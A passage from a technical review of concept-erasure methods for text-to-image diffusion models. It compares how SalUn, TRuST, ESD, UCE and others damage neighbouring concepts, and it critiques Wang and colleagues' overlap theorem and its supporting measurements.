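Mansi and colleagues see the same pattern when they remove a combination of concepts, such as "boy holding a gun", and try to keep its parts. This is a demanding test of selectivity because the target contains those parts. Both objectives kept "boy" and "gun" recognisable on their own, but CSR preserved the individual concepts better across the paper's examples. Mansi and colleagues suggest that CIP's harder constraint suppresses weights that the combination shares with its parts. Recomputing the mask can't prevent this, because it would keep selecting the shared weights.

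The presence test they used is also easy to pass. They note that a TIFA score of 1.0 for "boy" or "gun" is expected, because with such a short prompt the score mostly reflects whether the subject appears in the image. An image of a boy with a distorted face could still score 1.0.

Damage also built up as CSR removed more combinations. FID had risen by 0.03 after one combination, 0.14 after two, 0.26 after three and 0.75 after four. These increases are small, but they grow faster than the number of targets.

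### Forty protected concepts and forty held out

To check whether TRuST preserves only the concepts it trains on, Mansi and colleagues split the 80 COCO concepts in half. They used 40 in the preservation loss and tested the edited model on both halves. The table gives the CLIP scores on the same scale as the earlier ones.

| | Protected concepts | Held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 31.01 | 30.91 |
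| After 50 steps with CIP | 30.53 | 30.68 |

The held-out concepts were barely affected, and Mansi and colleagues conclude that the choice of preservation set has almost no effect on other concepts. But the protected concepts lost about twice as much as the held-out ones, 0.48 points against 0.23. The difference may be chance, but if protection had helped, the protected concepts should have lost less. The simplest explanation is that most of these 80 concepts were never at much risk, so protecting half of them achieved little.

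That would be unsurprising, because COCO's categories include traffic lights, pizzas and toothbrushes, which have little to do with most targets. Wang and colleagues similarly note that nearly all of a target's overlap in the model's activations comes from nearby concepts. A held-out set of everyday objects therefore consists mostly of control concepts, with perhaps one or two neighbours by chance.

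The average would also hide damage to those neighbours. When Mansi and colleagues deliberately removed a combination of concepts, its CLIP score fell by about 12 points. If one of the 40 held-out concepts fell by the same amount and the other 39 didn't change, the average would fall by 0.3 points. It actually fell by 0.23, which could mean a slight decline everywhere or the near-total loss of a single concept. Separate scores for the 40 concepts would show which happened.

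The test may also have come too early to show all the damage. It took place after 50 steps, whereas CIP took 100 steps in the paper's comparison of training times.

A sharper version of this test would divide the concepts by similarity instead of at random. For an edit that removes dogs, one could protect only vehicles, furniture and food, then measure cats, wolves and foxes separately to see how much harm the recomputed mask allows to related concepts that are not directly protected. One could then add wolves to the protected set and check whether foxes improve, which would show whether protecting one related concept helps another.

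### Flowers and Van Gogh

The clearest sign of spillover from the complete method comes from a test on painting. Mansi and colleagues used CIP to remove Van Gogh's style, then generated pictures from 300 prompts that asked for various objects in that style. They scored each picture once for the style and once for the other content named in the prompt.

| | Van Gogh's style | Other content |
|---|---|---|
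| Unedited model | 0.883 | 0.933 |
| After 10 steps with CIP | 0.183 | 0.817 |

If the second score is the share of pictures that contained the requested object, the edit lost the object in about 35 of the 300 pictures. Mansi and colleagues traced the drop to natural subjects such as roses, other flowers and trees. They suggest that the model associates these subjects with Van Gogh, who painted them often. That would make them neighbours of the target, but a list of neighbours based only on similar meanings, such as other Post-Impressionist painters, would miss them.

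After CIP was used to remove Van Gogh, the average of UA and retaining accuracy was 98.23 percent on UnlearnCanvas, an ordinary benchmark of pictures for testing the removal of styles and objects. This score gave little sign of the loss of flowers, which Mansi and colleagues found only when they looked at which content had disappeared.

The test doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to generate flowers in general. Every prompt also included Van Gogh's name, and an edit that changes how the model responds to his name could disturb the rest of the picture without affecting flowers in other prompts. Testing prompts for a rose with no painter named, and for a rose in the style of Monet, would help show whether the edit damaged the model's concept of flowers or only its response to Van Gogh's name.

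## Measuring the damage to neighbouring concepts

Removing Van Gogh's style also destroyed the model's ability to generate flowers, but the benchmark average barely showed this because it combined results across many concepts. Suppose a test covers 100 concepts, and a classifier recognises each in 90 percent of its pictures. If an edit ruins five concepts completely and leaves the other 95 untouched, the average falls from 90 to 85.5 percent, a relative drop of 5 percent. An edit that cut the recognition rate of all 100 concepts by that same 5 percent would produce the same average.

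Scores such as FID can miss even more of the damage. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) used ESD to remove 33 targets from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including celebrities, cartoon characters and painters' styles. FID on everyday captions rose only from 13.2 to 14.5. But for prompts using the words closest in meaning to each target, the share of pictures showing the right thing fell from 59 to 26 percent. Early evaluations relied largely on coarse scores for generic prompts, according to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), while newer ones increasingly report related concepts separately.

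### From pictures to a preservation score

To measure spillover, one first chooses some neighbours of the target and some unrelated controls. The original and edited models then draw each of them from the same prompts and the same random seeds. A seed fixes the noise from which a picture starts, so differences between the two sets come from the edit and not from luck. A classifier labels every picture, and the shares it recognises give the neighbour preservation score (NP):

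$$\text{NP} = \frac{100}{|N|} \sum_{c \in N} \frac{A_{\text{after}}(c)}{A_{\text{before}}(c)}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neighbours, and $A(c)$ is the share of pictures from prompts for concept $c$ in which the classifier detects $c$. Control preservation (CP) is the same average over the controls. Wang and colleagues introduced NP in this form and call the difference CP − NP the damage gap.

Dividing by the earlier score makes allowance for concepts that the original model already drew badly, but it also gives those concepts a lot of influence. In this invented example, each model draws 50 pictures of each neighbour:

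| Neighbour | Recognised before | Recognised after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Zebra | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Mule | 5 | 2 | 40% |

NP is 60. The mule lowers NP more than the donkey does, although the mule lost only three pictures and the donkey lost 20. If the mule count had risen to ten by chance, its ratio would be 200 percent and NP would be 113, even though the donkey count had halved.

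A low NP with a high CP means that the edit mostly damaged related concepts, while low values of both mean that it damaged the model in general. The gap between the two scores is misleading without the scores themselves. When Wang and colleagues removed the concept of horses with STEREO, a method that suppresses a target very broadly, NP was 14.7 and CP was 27.0. The gap of 12 points was smaller than ESD's 16, although STEREO ruined most of what they tested, while ESD had an NP of 81.

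### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues applied this procedure to thirteen unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as targets. For each method and target, they generated a standard set of 100 pictures from prompts naming the target, 50 for each of ten candidate neighbours, and 50 for each of three controls, such as cactus, jellyfish and melon. They generated another 100 to 235 pictures from prompts that hint at the target without naming it. They calculated NP using only the five to seven candidates whose activations were close to those of the target.

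The classifier was a version of CLIP that assigned each picture the closest of 65 labels: the five targets, their 50 candidate neighbours and ten unrelated things. It correctly recognised 97 percent of 500 labelled pictures of the targets and had a false-positive rate of 0.55 percent.

The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods.

| Method | Neuron mask | UA | NP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
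| SalUn | fixed | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| TRuST | recomputed | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| ESD | none | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| UCE | none | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| CPE | none | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | none | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |

None of the thirteen methods had both a UA above 90 and an NP above 80 on average. UCE had the highest NP but removed the targets less thoroughly, and its results varied a lot between targets. STEREO removed nearly all of its targets but had an NP of only 18.0.

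SalUn and TRuST removed the targets about equally well, so comparing their NP is reasonable. TRuST, which recomputes its mask, preserved neighbours better by 18 points but still lost almost a quarter of them. This result is consistent with a fixed mask adding to spillover but doesn't prove it, because the methods also differ in many other ways.

One such difference is how much of the network they edit. Wang and colleagues' version of TRuST treats a whole attention head as a concept neuron, which fits the earlier suspicion that TRuST's small neuron counts refer to blocks of weights. SalUn's mask covered half the weights, so SalUn's lower NP could be due to the mask's size as much as the mask's age.

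CPE and AdvUnlearn show that a method can do better than SalUn without recomputing a mask. CPE trains small gates attached to the attention layers, and AdvUnlearn trains the model to resist prompts that try to bring the target back. Neither selects neurons, yet both beat SalUn on removal, neighbours and controls. Thorough removal therefore did not require the damage SalUn caused. TRuST's NP was less than five points above that of CPE and AdvUnlearn, and TRuST removed the targets less completely.

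### SalUn and ESD target by target

On average, SalUn damaged related concepts much more than ESD did, even though it edits only selected weights. This suggests that restricting an edit in this way doesn't protect related concepts, but part of the difference may be that ESD also removed less of the target. On prompts that only hint at the target, ESD's models still generated it in about 21 percent of pictures, compared with 13 percent for SalUn.

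| Target | SalUn UA | SalUn NP | SalUn CP | ESD UA | ESD NP | ESD CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Bear | 99.5 | 53.9 | 89.0 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 95.0 |
| Horse | 95.0 | 39.4 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 97.0 |
| Cat | 87.0 | 73.0 | 100 | 66.0 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| Castle | 97.0 | 67.6 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 99.0 |

Bear is the only target that ESD removed almost as thoroughly as SalUn did, and the two methods damaged its neighbours nearly equally. On the other four targets, ESD's UA was 9 to 21 points lower than SalUn's, and its NP was clearly higher. Some of ESD's apparent advantage in preserving neighbours therefore probably comes from stopping earlier. One could test this by saving checkpoints of both models during training and comparing them at the same UA, such as 90.

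The dog result partly reflects general damage to the model. SalUn's CP fell to 76, so the edit also made the model worse at drawing cacti and other unrelated things. The horse edit remains the clearest case of selective damage in SalUn's results.

### Classifier errors and uneven image counts

The reported error rates are weak evidence of how accurately the classifier labels the pictures that determine NP. Wang and colleagues checked the classifier only on the five targets, scoring each against the other four, and telling a dog from a castle is much easier than telling a donkey from a mule. Before any edit, the classifier recognised only 54 percent of the neighbour and control pictures in the castle test. If it recognised nearly all the controls, it must have missed well over half of the pictures of citadels, manors and similar buildings.

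Wang and colleagues point out that the same classifier evaluates every method. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it doesn't remove every bias from the percentages. Suppose an edit reduces the true share of donkeys from 90 to 30 percent, so true preservation is a third. If the classifier misses a fifth of real donkeys both before and after the edit, measured preservation is still a third. But if it recognises every donkey and also labels a tenth of the other pictures as donkeys, the measured shares are 91 and 37 percent, which gives a preservation of 41 percent. Such false positives make the edit look less damaging than it is.

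The number of pictures also varied. SalUn's bear test used 272 neighbour pictures instead of 500, and the original model's horse, cat and castle tests used about 480 neighbour and control pictures instead of 650. Even with the full 50 pictures per neighbour, results can vary considerably by chance. If the classifier recognises 35 of 50 before the edit and 20 of 50 after it, the ratio is 57 percent with a standard error of about 11 points, assuming the two sets vary independently. Averaging five such neighbours reduces the error to about 5 points. Chance could therefore easily explain the 4-point difference between SalUn and ESD on bears, but not the 42-point difference on horses. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

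A few of SalUn's figures are also hard to reconcile. After the cat edit, the classifier recognised only 35 percent of all candidate and control pictures, down from 86 percent. With an NP of 73.0 and a CP of 100, one would expect a much smaller fall, so the NP may be too favourable to SalUn.

The problem is worse in a follow-up test, in which Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car as targets. SalUn's NP was between 62.7 and 73.1. For butterfly, however, CP was 93.9 while the classifier supposedly recognised 0.9 percent of all candidate and control pictures, and these two figures can hardly both be right. The results for the added targets are therefore weak evidence about SalUn, though those for the original five are mostly plausible.

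### Which concepts count as neighbours

A more basic problem is that many of the neighbours are examples of the target. The five neighbours of dog are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. A model that can still draw all of them has not forgotten dogs in any ordinary sense, yet it would get a perfect NP. The neighbours of horse include mares, stallions and foals as well as donkeys and zebras. Cat is least affected, since its neighbours are kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah, and only kitten is an example of the target.

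Other tests score such pictures the opposite way, so the same picture of a kitten can raise the score in one test and lower it in another. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) counts a kitten as a sign that the target "cat" was not fully removed. Similarly, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), a model that has unlearned vehicles should also stop generating cars and trucks.

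The choice also affects UA. If the prompt "dog" produces a labrador and the classifier picks the label "labrador", Wang and colleagues' test counts the dog as removed. A method that replaced all dogs with one breed could therefore score well on both UA and NP without removing dogs. Publishing the score of each neighbour, or at least separating labradors from wolves and donkeys from mares, would show how much of the measured damage was unwanted. For now, SalUn's 58.0 on dogs is a poor estimate of what happens to animals other than dogs.

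Researchers also differ in how they find neighbours. Wang and colleagues compare activations inside the model. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* ranks concepts by the similarity of their CLIP text encodings, so bus and truck are close to car, and fork is far away. Moon and colleagues use CLIP scores to pick the 100 words closest to the target from WordNet, a large English dictionary database, and generate ten pictures of each.

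Their broader search found neighbours few people would have listed. After ESD removed Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the share of pictures from the prompt "a photo of banana" that contained a banana fell from 80 to 20 percent. For lemons, the share fell from 90 to 30 percent. MACE still drew bananas but in the wrong colour, which suggests that removing Pikachu had also partly removed yellow. Ten pictures per word is too few to rank the methods on bananas, but several methods show the same pattern, which a test with only other cartoon characters as neighbours would have missed.

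Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, object to choosing neighbours by assumed similarity because this builds the expected answer into the test. They propose removing each concept in a set separately and testing every edited model on the whole set. The pattern of damage would show which concepts were neighbours. This approach takes far more computation, since 65 concepts would require 65 edited models and 4,225 combinations of target and tested concept.

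Similarity is still a reasonable starting point for choosing which concepts to test. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of concepts, found that the original Stable Diffusion drew concepts similar to the removal target about as well as randomly chosen ones, except for sexual and other unsafe content. After editing with any of four methods, including ESD and UCE, it did worse on the similar concepts than on the random ones. For example, removing bicycles made it worse at drawing motorbikes. It is unlikely that the similar concepts were just harder to draw, since the original model drew both groups about equally well.

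Controls also need to be chosen carefully. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that damage was usually limited to a few concepts, but "Bell Cote" and "Oboe" were damaged whichever concept was removed. "Oboe" would be a poor control, because its decline would look like general damage. With only three controls, as in Wang and colleagues' test, one that lost 60 percent of its recognisable pictures would lower CP by 20 points and make the damage to neighbours look less selective.

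### A benchmark that favours SalUn

SalUn did much better in an earlier test. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas*, a collection of pictures showing 20 kinds of objects in 60 artistic styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on it, removed objects and styles one at a time with nine methods, and trained a classifier to recognise both. The table shows the results for object removal.

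| Method | Selects weights | UA | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | yes | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| Scissorhands | yes | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| EraseDiff | no | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| ESD | no | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | no | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |

When the target was an object, SalUn preserved both other objects and styles better than any of the other eight methods, with a fairly high level of removal. It also did well when the target was a style, with a UA of 86.3 and recognition of 90.4 percent for other styles and 95.1 percent for objects. Three methods kept other styles more recognisable, but their UA was only about 60. ESD removed styles more thoroughly than SalUn, with a UA of 98.6, but its recognition rate for other styles was only 81.0 percent.

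These results show that a fixed mask doesn't always cause heavy damage, but they don't show that the mask was responsible for SalUn's success. EraseDiff, which has no neuron mask, matched SalUn on removal and almost matched it on other objects, though it damaged styles badly. Scissorhands, like SalUn, selects the weights estimated to be important for the target, but it did worse than SalUn on every measure in the table.

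These results differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because the tests count different concepts as related. In UnlearnCanvas, the "in-domain" score for an object covers all the other objects. If the target is dogs, that includes cats and horses, but also the sea and trees. The fine-tuned model may also behave differently from ordinary Stable Diffusion, because its training concentrated on the 20 objects and 60 styles in the test.

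Training settings are a less obvious explanation. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) followed UnlearnCanvas's code for SalUn and trained for ten passes through the data, with a mask covering half the weights. Wang and colleagues used the same mask size and learning rate but trained for only five passes. Unless the amounts of data differed greatly, longer training does not explain the greater damage they found.

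Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also created SalUn, included one harder test, in which the target was a combination such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. The model should still draw other objects in that style, and dogs in other styles, so the nearest neighbours share half of the target. SalUn kept 62 percent of the pictures recognisable when the style was shared and 71 percent when the object was shared, compared with 5 and 15 percent for ESD. But SalUn failed to remove the target more than half the time, with a UA of 42 against 91 for ESD.

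### Spillover without a neuron mask

Amara and colleagues' EraseBench and the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* test neither SalUn nor TRuST. They are still relevant to the case against fixed masks because they show how much spillover occurs in methods that don't select neurons.

For EraseBench, Amara and colleagues used language models and an existing classification of objects to assemble over 100 concepts, and people checked that the original Stable Diffusion model could draw them. They removed ten objects from the model and tested visually similar ones, such as tigers after removing cats. The original model's pictures of these neighbours were recognisable 85.0 percent of the time. That figure fell to between 64.3 and 66.4 percent with ESD, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn, and to 82.7 percent with UCE. But with UCE, the object it was meant to remove was still recognisable in 41.8 percent of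 pictures, more than with any of the other methods.

The damage was greater for artists' styles, with recognition of similar artists falling from 69.0 percent to 40.3 percent with ESD and to 22.8 percent with Receler. A fixed set of concept neurons can't be the cause in any of these cases, so some of SalUn's damage might well have occurred with a different mask or no mask.

The figures also depend heavily on the test, as ESD's results show. Relative to the original model, ESD kept about 78 percent of recognisable neighbours in EraseBench's object test and 81 percent in Wang and colleagues' test, but only 44 percent in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. That benchmark's targets were mostly celebrities, characters and styles. Moon and colleagues also used a different detector for it, which was correct about 83 percent of the time when they checked it on characters and artistic styles.

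UCE's ranking is another reason to doubt how far UnlearnCanvas's results apply elsewhere. UCE preserved related concepts best in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, in EraseBench and in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but it was the worst of nine methods at preserving other objects in UnlearnCanvas. SalUn's excellent scores in UnlearnCanvas may be equally specific to that setting. The newest public leaderboard, in *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), compares twelve methods under common conditions, but it can't be used to check this because it covers only nudity and includes neither SalUn nor TRuST.

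Recognition can also miss damage to image quality. A badly drawn tiger may still be recognisable as a tiger, so an NP close to 100 would not rule out visible flaws. Amara and colleagues therefore used a model trained on human feedback to score pictures for such flaws, with higher scores meaning fewer flaws. When UCE removed cats, the score for related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, even though UCE had barely reduced recognition across EraseBench's similar objects. Eleven people also compared pictures from the original model and the UCE-edited ones. They preferred the originals for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them.

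## How much damage shared representations make unavoidable

ESD, UCE and other methods that select no neurons also damage neighbouring concepts. Perhaps the model represents horses and donkeys so similarly that no edit can remove one without affecting the other. Even a perfect choice of neurons would then reduce the damage but not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues argue for this view with a theorem about the least disturbance that any unlearning method must cause.

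### Measuring the overlap between concepts

Wang and colleagues treat a concept as a region in the space of activations. They take the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, at denoising step 25 of 50, and average it over all locations in the picture. Each prompt $p$ then gives a single vector $\Phi(p)$ with more than a thousand dimensions. The activation region $\mathcal{R}_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of these vectors from all prompts whose pictures contain $c$.

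Two prompts almost never give exactly the same point, so the definition widens each region to include everything within a radius $\rho$ of it. The overlap coefficient of a target $u$ is the fraction of its widened region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} \mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

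A value of 0 means that the target shares none of its region, and 1 means that it shares all of it.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. The sentences are the same for every concept except for one word, as in "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field". The radius is the median distance between two horse points, measured by the angle between the vectors. The estimate $\hat\kappa$ is the share of horse points that have at least one point from a neighbouring concept within that radius. It comes to 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. (With exactly 50 points, the share would have to be a multiple of 0.02, so most of these values must come from more points or from an average of several runs.)

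Mares alone cover 78 percent of the points for horse. But a mare is a horse, so much of the 0.81 is the concept overlapping with itself. Donkeys cover 41 percent, zebras 30 and mules 22, and these figures are more useful for judging overlap with animals that an edit should spare. Using the same sentences for every concept could also bring the points closer together, but the same sentences were used for unrelated controls such as jellyfish, which added nothing to the overlap.

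Wang and colleagues describe $\hat\kappa$ as a lower bound on $\kappa$ because it counts only neighbours. However, $\hat\kappa$ is a share of points and $\kappa$ is a share of volume, so $\hat\kappa$ can exceed $\kappa$. In a thousand dimensions, two equal balls whose centres are one radius apart share almost no volume, yet $\hat\kappa$ would count their centres as overlapping. A safer reading of $\hat\kappa$ is the share of horse prompts that resemble some neighbour's prompt at this layer.

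### The theorem and its proof

The theorem involves two more quantities. One is $\varepsilon$, the highest chance, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still produces the target. It covers indirect prompts such as "a jockey at the racetrack" as well as those that name a horse. The other is $L$, which limits how fast the output can change with the activation: if a prompt's point moves by a distance $d$, the chance of a horse in the picture changes by at most $L \times d$. Writing $\hat\theta$ for the edited weights, the theorem states that

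$$\mathbb{E}_{p\,\sim\,\text{other concepts}}\left[\lVert \Phi_{\hat\theta}(p) - \Phi_\theta(p) \rVert\right] \geq \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

The left side is the average displacement, meaning how far the edit moves the points of prompts for other concepts.

The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit. The edit lowers its chance of producing one from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$, a drop of at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the definition of $L$, the prompt's point must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

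If a donkey prompt's point lies in the overlap, it is also in the widened horse region, so the proof assumes that the edit moves it by at least the same distance, $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts lies in the overlap, the average displacement over all those prompts is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

The argument does not depend on how the edit works, so if it is correct, it applies equally to SalUn's fixed mask, TRuST's recomputed mask and methods that select no neurons. Whenever $\kappa$ is above zero, no method could remove the target completely without disturbing other concepts.

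To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues varied prompts, for example by replacing "horse" with "stallion", "pony" or "castle", or by moving the horse from a field to a beach. They divided the change in a classifier's probability by the distance the point moved, and the ratio never exceeded 0.174. With this value for $L$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, a horse point must move by at least 0.95 / 0.174 = 5.46. The minimum average displacement is then 0.81 × 5.46 = 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle.

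Removing horses with TRuST moved the points of horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those of neighbours (pony, donkey and deer) by 8.8, and those of controls (castle and car) by 3.1. Neighbours also moved further than controls with the five other methods Wang and colleagues measured.

The bound applies to the average over all other concepts, so these figures alone do not show that it holds. TRuST's average would reach 4.4 only if at least 23 percent of the other prompts were for neighbours. Horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other labels in the classifier's list, or 11 percent, which would give an average of about 3.7.

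This doesn't refute the theorem, since TRuST may leave some prompt with more than a 5 percent chance of producing a horse. The true $L$ may also be larger than 0.174, which would weaken the bound, since the highest ratio in a sample of prompts may be lower than the highest ratio overall. Wang and colleagues also measured $L$ only within the unedited model, while the proof compares the model before and after the edit.

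### A share of the wrong region

A more serious problem is that the last step of the proof uses the overlap coefficient, which is the share of the horse region that other concepts occupy. The step needs the share of other concepts' prompts that land in the horse region, which can be very different.

Suppose there are 100 other concepts, five of which are neighbours of horse, and half of the prompts for each neighbour fall in the overlap. Together, the five neighbours could easily cover 80 percent of the horse region, making $\kappa$ 0.8. But only half of 5 percent, or 2.5 percent, of the prompts for other concepts are in the overlap. The minimum average displacement is then 0.14 instead of 4.4.

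Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the second share is at least $\kappa$, which they say holds when activations are spread roughly evenly within each concept's region. But in the example, the assumption fails even if activations are spread perfectly evenly, because 95 of the 100 concepts are far from horses.

Restricting the claim to neighbours helps a great deal. In the example, half of the neighbours' prompts are in the overlap, so their average displacement must be at least 2.7. It is also closer to what NP measures. But it requires estimating the share of donkey and zebra prompts that land in the horse region, which can't be computed from $\hat\kappa$, because a few unusual donkey points in the middle of the horse cluster could cover many horse points even if most donkey points were far away.

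Overlap between concepts can be lopsided. In a small test on SDXL with only ten concepts, Wang and colleagues got a $\hat\kappa$ of 0.72 for horse but 0 for both pony and donkey. Part of the difference may come from the radius, which the procedure sets separately for each target.

### Can the whole network tell them apart?

The proof also assumes that the edit moves a donkey prompt as far as a horse prompt if their points are close together. But the points are averages from one layer, and two prompts with similar averages can differ in their words, in what the layer does at each location, and in every other layer. Any of these differences could make the edit affect the two prompts differently.

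The complete model can evidently tell a horse from a donkey, since it draws whichever one the prompt requests. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used Stable Diffusion to classify pictures. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove it under each candidate description, and used the quality of the result to judge how well the description fit. This worked about as well as CLIP across a wide range of datasets. The model therefore contains the information needed to distinguish such concepts, though this doesn't show that a small edit can exploit it.

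Much of the information used to generate an image seems to bypass the middle of the U-Net. In *BK-SDM*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2023) deleted the entire middle stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the layer where Wang and colleagues measure overlap. Without retraining, FID on everyday captions rose only from 13.05 to 15.60. *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss* (2024) reports that SDXL can also lose its middle block with little effect on image quality. These models can work without the middle because skip connections carry activations directly from the early layers to the late ones.

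Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the layer doesn't determine the picture and that skip connections go around it. They reply that $L$ describes the full network, so it also accounts for changes elsewhere. This keeps the first step of the proof valid. But if an edit removed horses mainly by changing what passes through the skip connections, the points in the middle would hardly move. $L$ would then have to be very large, and the minimum displacement would be close to zero. The reply also doesn't explain why a nearby donkey prompt has to move with the horse prompt.

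Repeating the overlap estimate at five other layers gave similar rankings of the five targets, with rank correlations of at least 0.80, so the ranking is not specific to the middle layer. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. But every estimate used averaged activations, so none shows what a method could separate using the full set of activations.

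### Moving a concept without damaging it

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a minimum only for how far activations move. It doesn't give a minimum for how much worse the model gets at drawing donkeys, because $L$ is only an upper limit on how much a picture can change for a given displacement.

A model retrained from scratch without pictures of horses is the extreme case of displacement. Its activations would be completely different for every prompt, but it might still draw donkeys perfectly well. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* uses comparison with a retrained model to define collateral forgetting as damage to other examples that retraining would have avoided. The theorem does not settle whether all the damage to donkeys is avoidable in this sense.

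The measurements also show that moving neighbours further does not consistently damage them more. SalUn's horse edit moved neighbours only 0.9 units further than controls, the smallest difference that Wang and colleagues report, yet it preserved neighbours less than half as well as controls. ESD moved neighbours furthest when it removed dogs, but that edit also had ESD's best NP, 93.5. Across ESD's five targets, the rank correlation between displacement and NP is 0.1. It should be strongly negative if greater displacement meant more damage.

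*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a minimum loss of fidelity that depends on how entangled the concepts are. It argues that, since the model has limited capacity, removing a concept requires changing weights that other prompts also use. This doesn't prove that damage is unavoidable, because a change to a shared weight can be harmless if other changes compensate for it.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) has a cleaner result for a different task, hiding one attribute, such as gender, in a fixed set of representations. If $X$ is the original representation and $A$ the attribute, a version that reveals nothing about $A$ can keep at most $H(X|A)$, the information that remains in $X$ once $A$ is known. For example, if $X$ is one of eight equally likely words and $A$ splits them into two groups of four, $X$ contains three bits and at most two can be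 kept. The lost bit identifies the group, so no unrelated information has to be removed. However, the result assumes that the groups have no representations in common, which may not hold for horses and donkeys.

### Does displacement grow with overlap?

Wang and colleagues tested whether edits disturb neighbours more when $\hat\kappa$ is higher, since a theorem with weak assumptions can still point to a real pattern. They used 200 neighbour prompts for each target and measured displacement at a later layer. They didn't average over locations, so the numbers are much larger than those for TRuST and can't be compared with them. The targets appear in order of $\hat\kappa$, from castle at 0.27 to dog at 0.89.

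| Target | ESD | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | EraseDiff | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 128.4 | 75.9 | 71.6 | 67.8 | 88.1 |
| Cat | 194.8 | 234.2 | 110.5 | 163.0 | 220.7 |
| Horse | 213.6 | 233.4 | 150.9 | 178.1 | 215.6 |
| Bear | 221.0 | 240.9 | 123.2 | 172.1 | 220.4 |
| Dog | 235.4 | 257.0 | 123.7 | 175.6 | 215.3 |
| Rank correlation with κ̂ | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

All five methods moved castle's neighbours much less than the four animals' neighbours. Among the animals, only ESD's displacement follows the predicted order exactly, and SalUn's hardly varies. Castle accounts for much of the correlation. If castle came last and the four animals were in random order, the rank correlation would average 0.5, and more than a third of the possible orders would give 0.70 or higher.

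The overlap and displacement values also come from different layers. At the layer where Wang and colleagues measured displacement, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, so the theorem would predict similar displacement for the two. But the neighbours of cat moved 1.5 to 3.1 times as far as those of castle. With overlap values from this layer, the correlations fall to 0.8 for ESD, 0.6 for STEREO, 0.5 for AdvUnlearn and EraseDiff, and −0.1 for SalUn.

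STEREO's displacement is almost exactly proportional to $\hat\kappa$ from the middle layer. Putting its results into the formula gives nearly the same $L$ for every target, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that STEREO operates close to the theoretical minimum. This is hard to believe, because AdvUnlearn removed bears as thoroughly as STEREO did but moved the neighbours only about half as far. Its UA was 99.0 against STEREO's 99.5, and it produced a bear for 1 percent of indirect prompts against 2 percent. STEREO must therefore be well above the minimum, unless $L$ differs between methods, in which case the formula can't predict how well the best possible method would do.

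### Ten targets and their neighbours

NP measures damage more directly than displacement does. But castle was the only original target with low overlap, so any difference between animals and buildings could look like an effect of overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, and removed each with ESD, EraseDiff, SalUn and STEREO. The table gives the average NP over these four methods for all ten targets.

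| Target | κ̂ | Average NP |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 67.5 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 65.0 |
| Fish | 0.52 | 62.0 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 61.7 |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 61.3 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 63.5 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 52.9 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 45.6 |
| Car | 0.83 | 58.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 58.4 |

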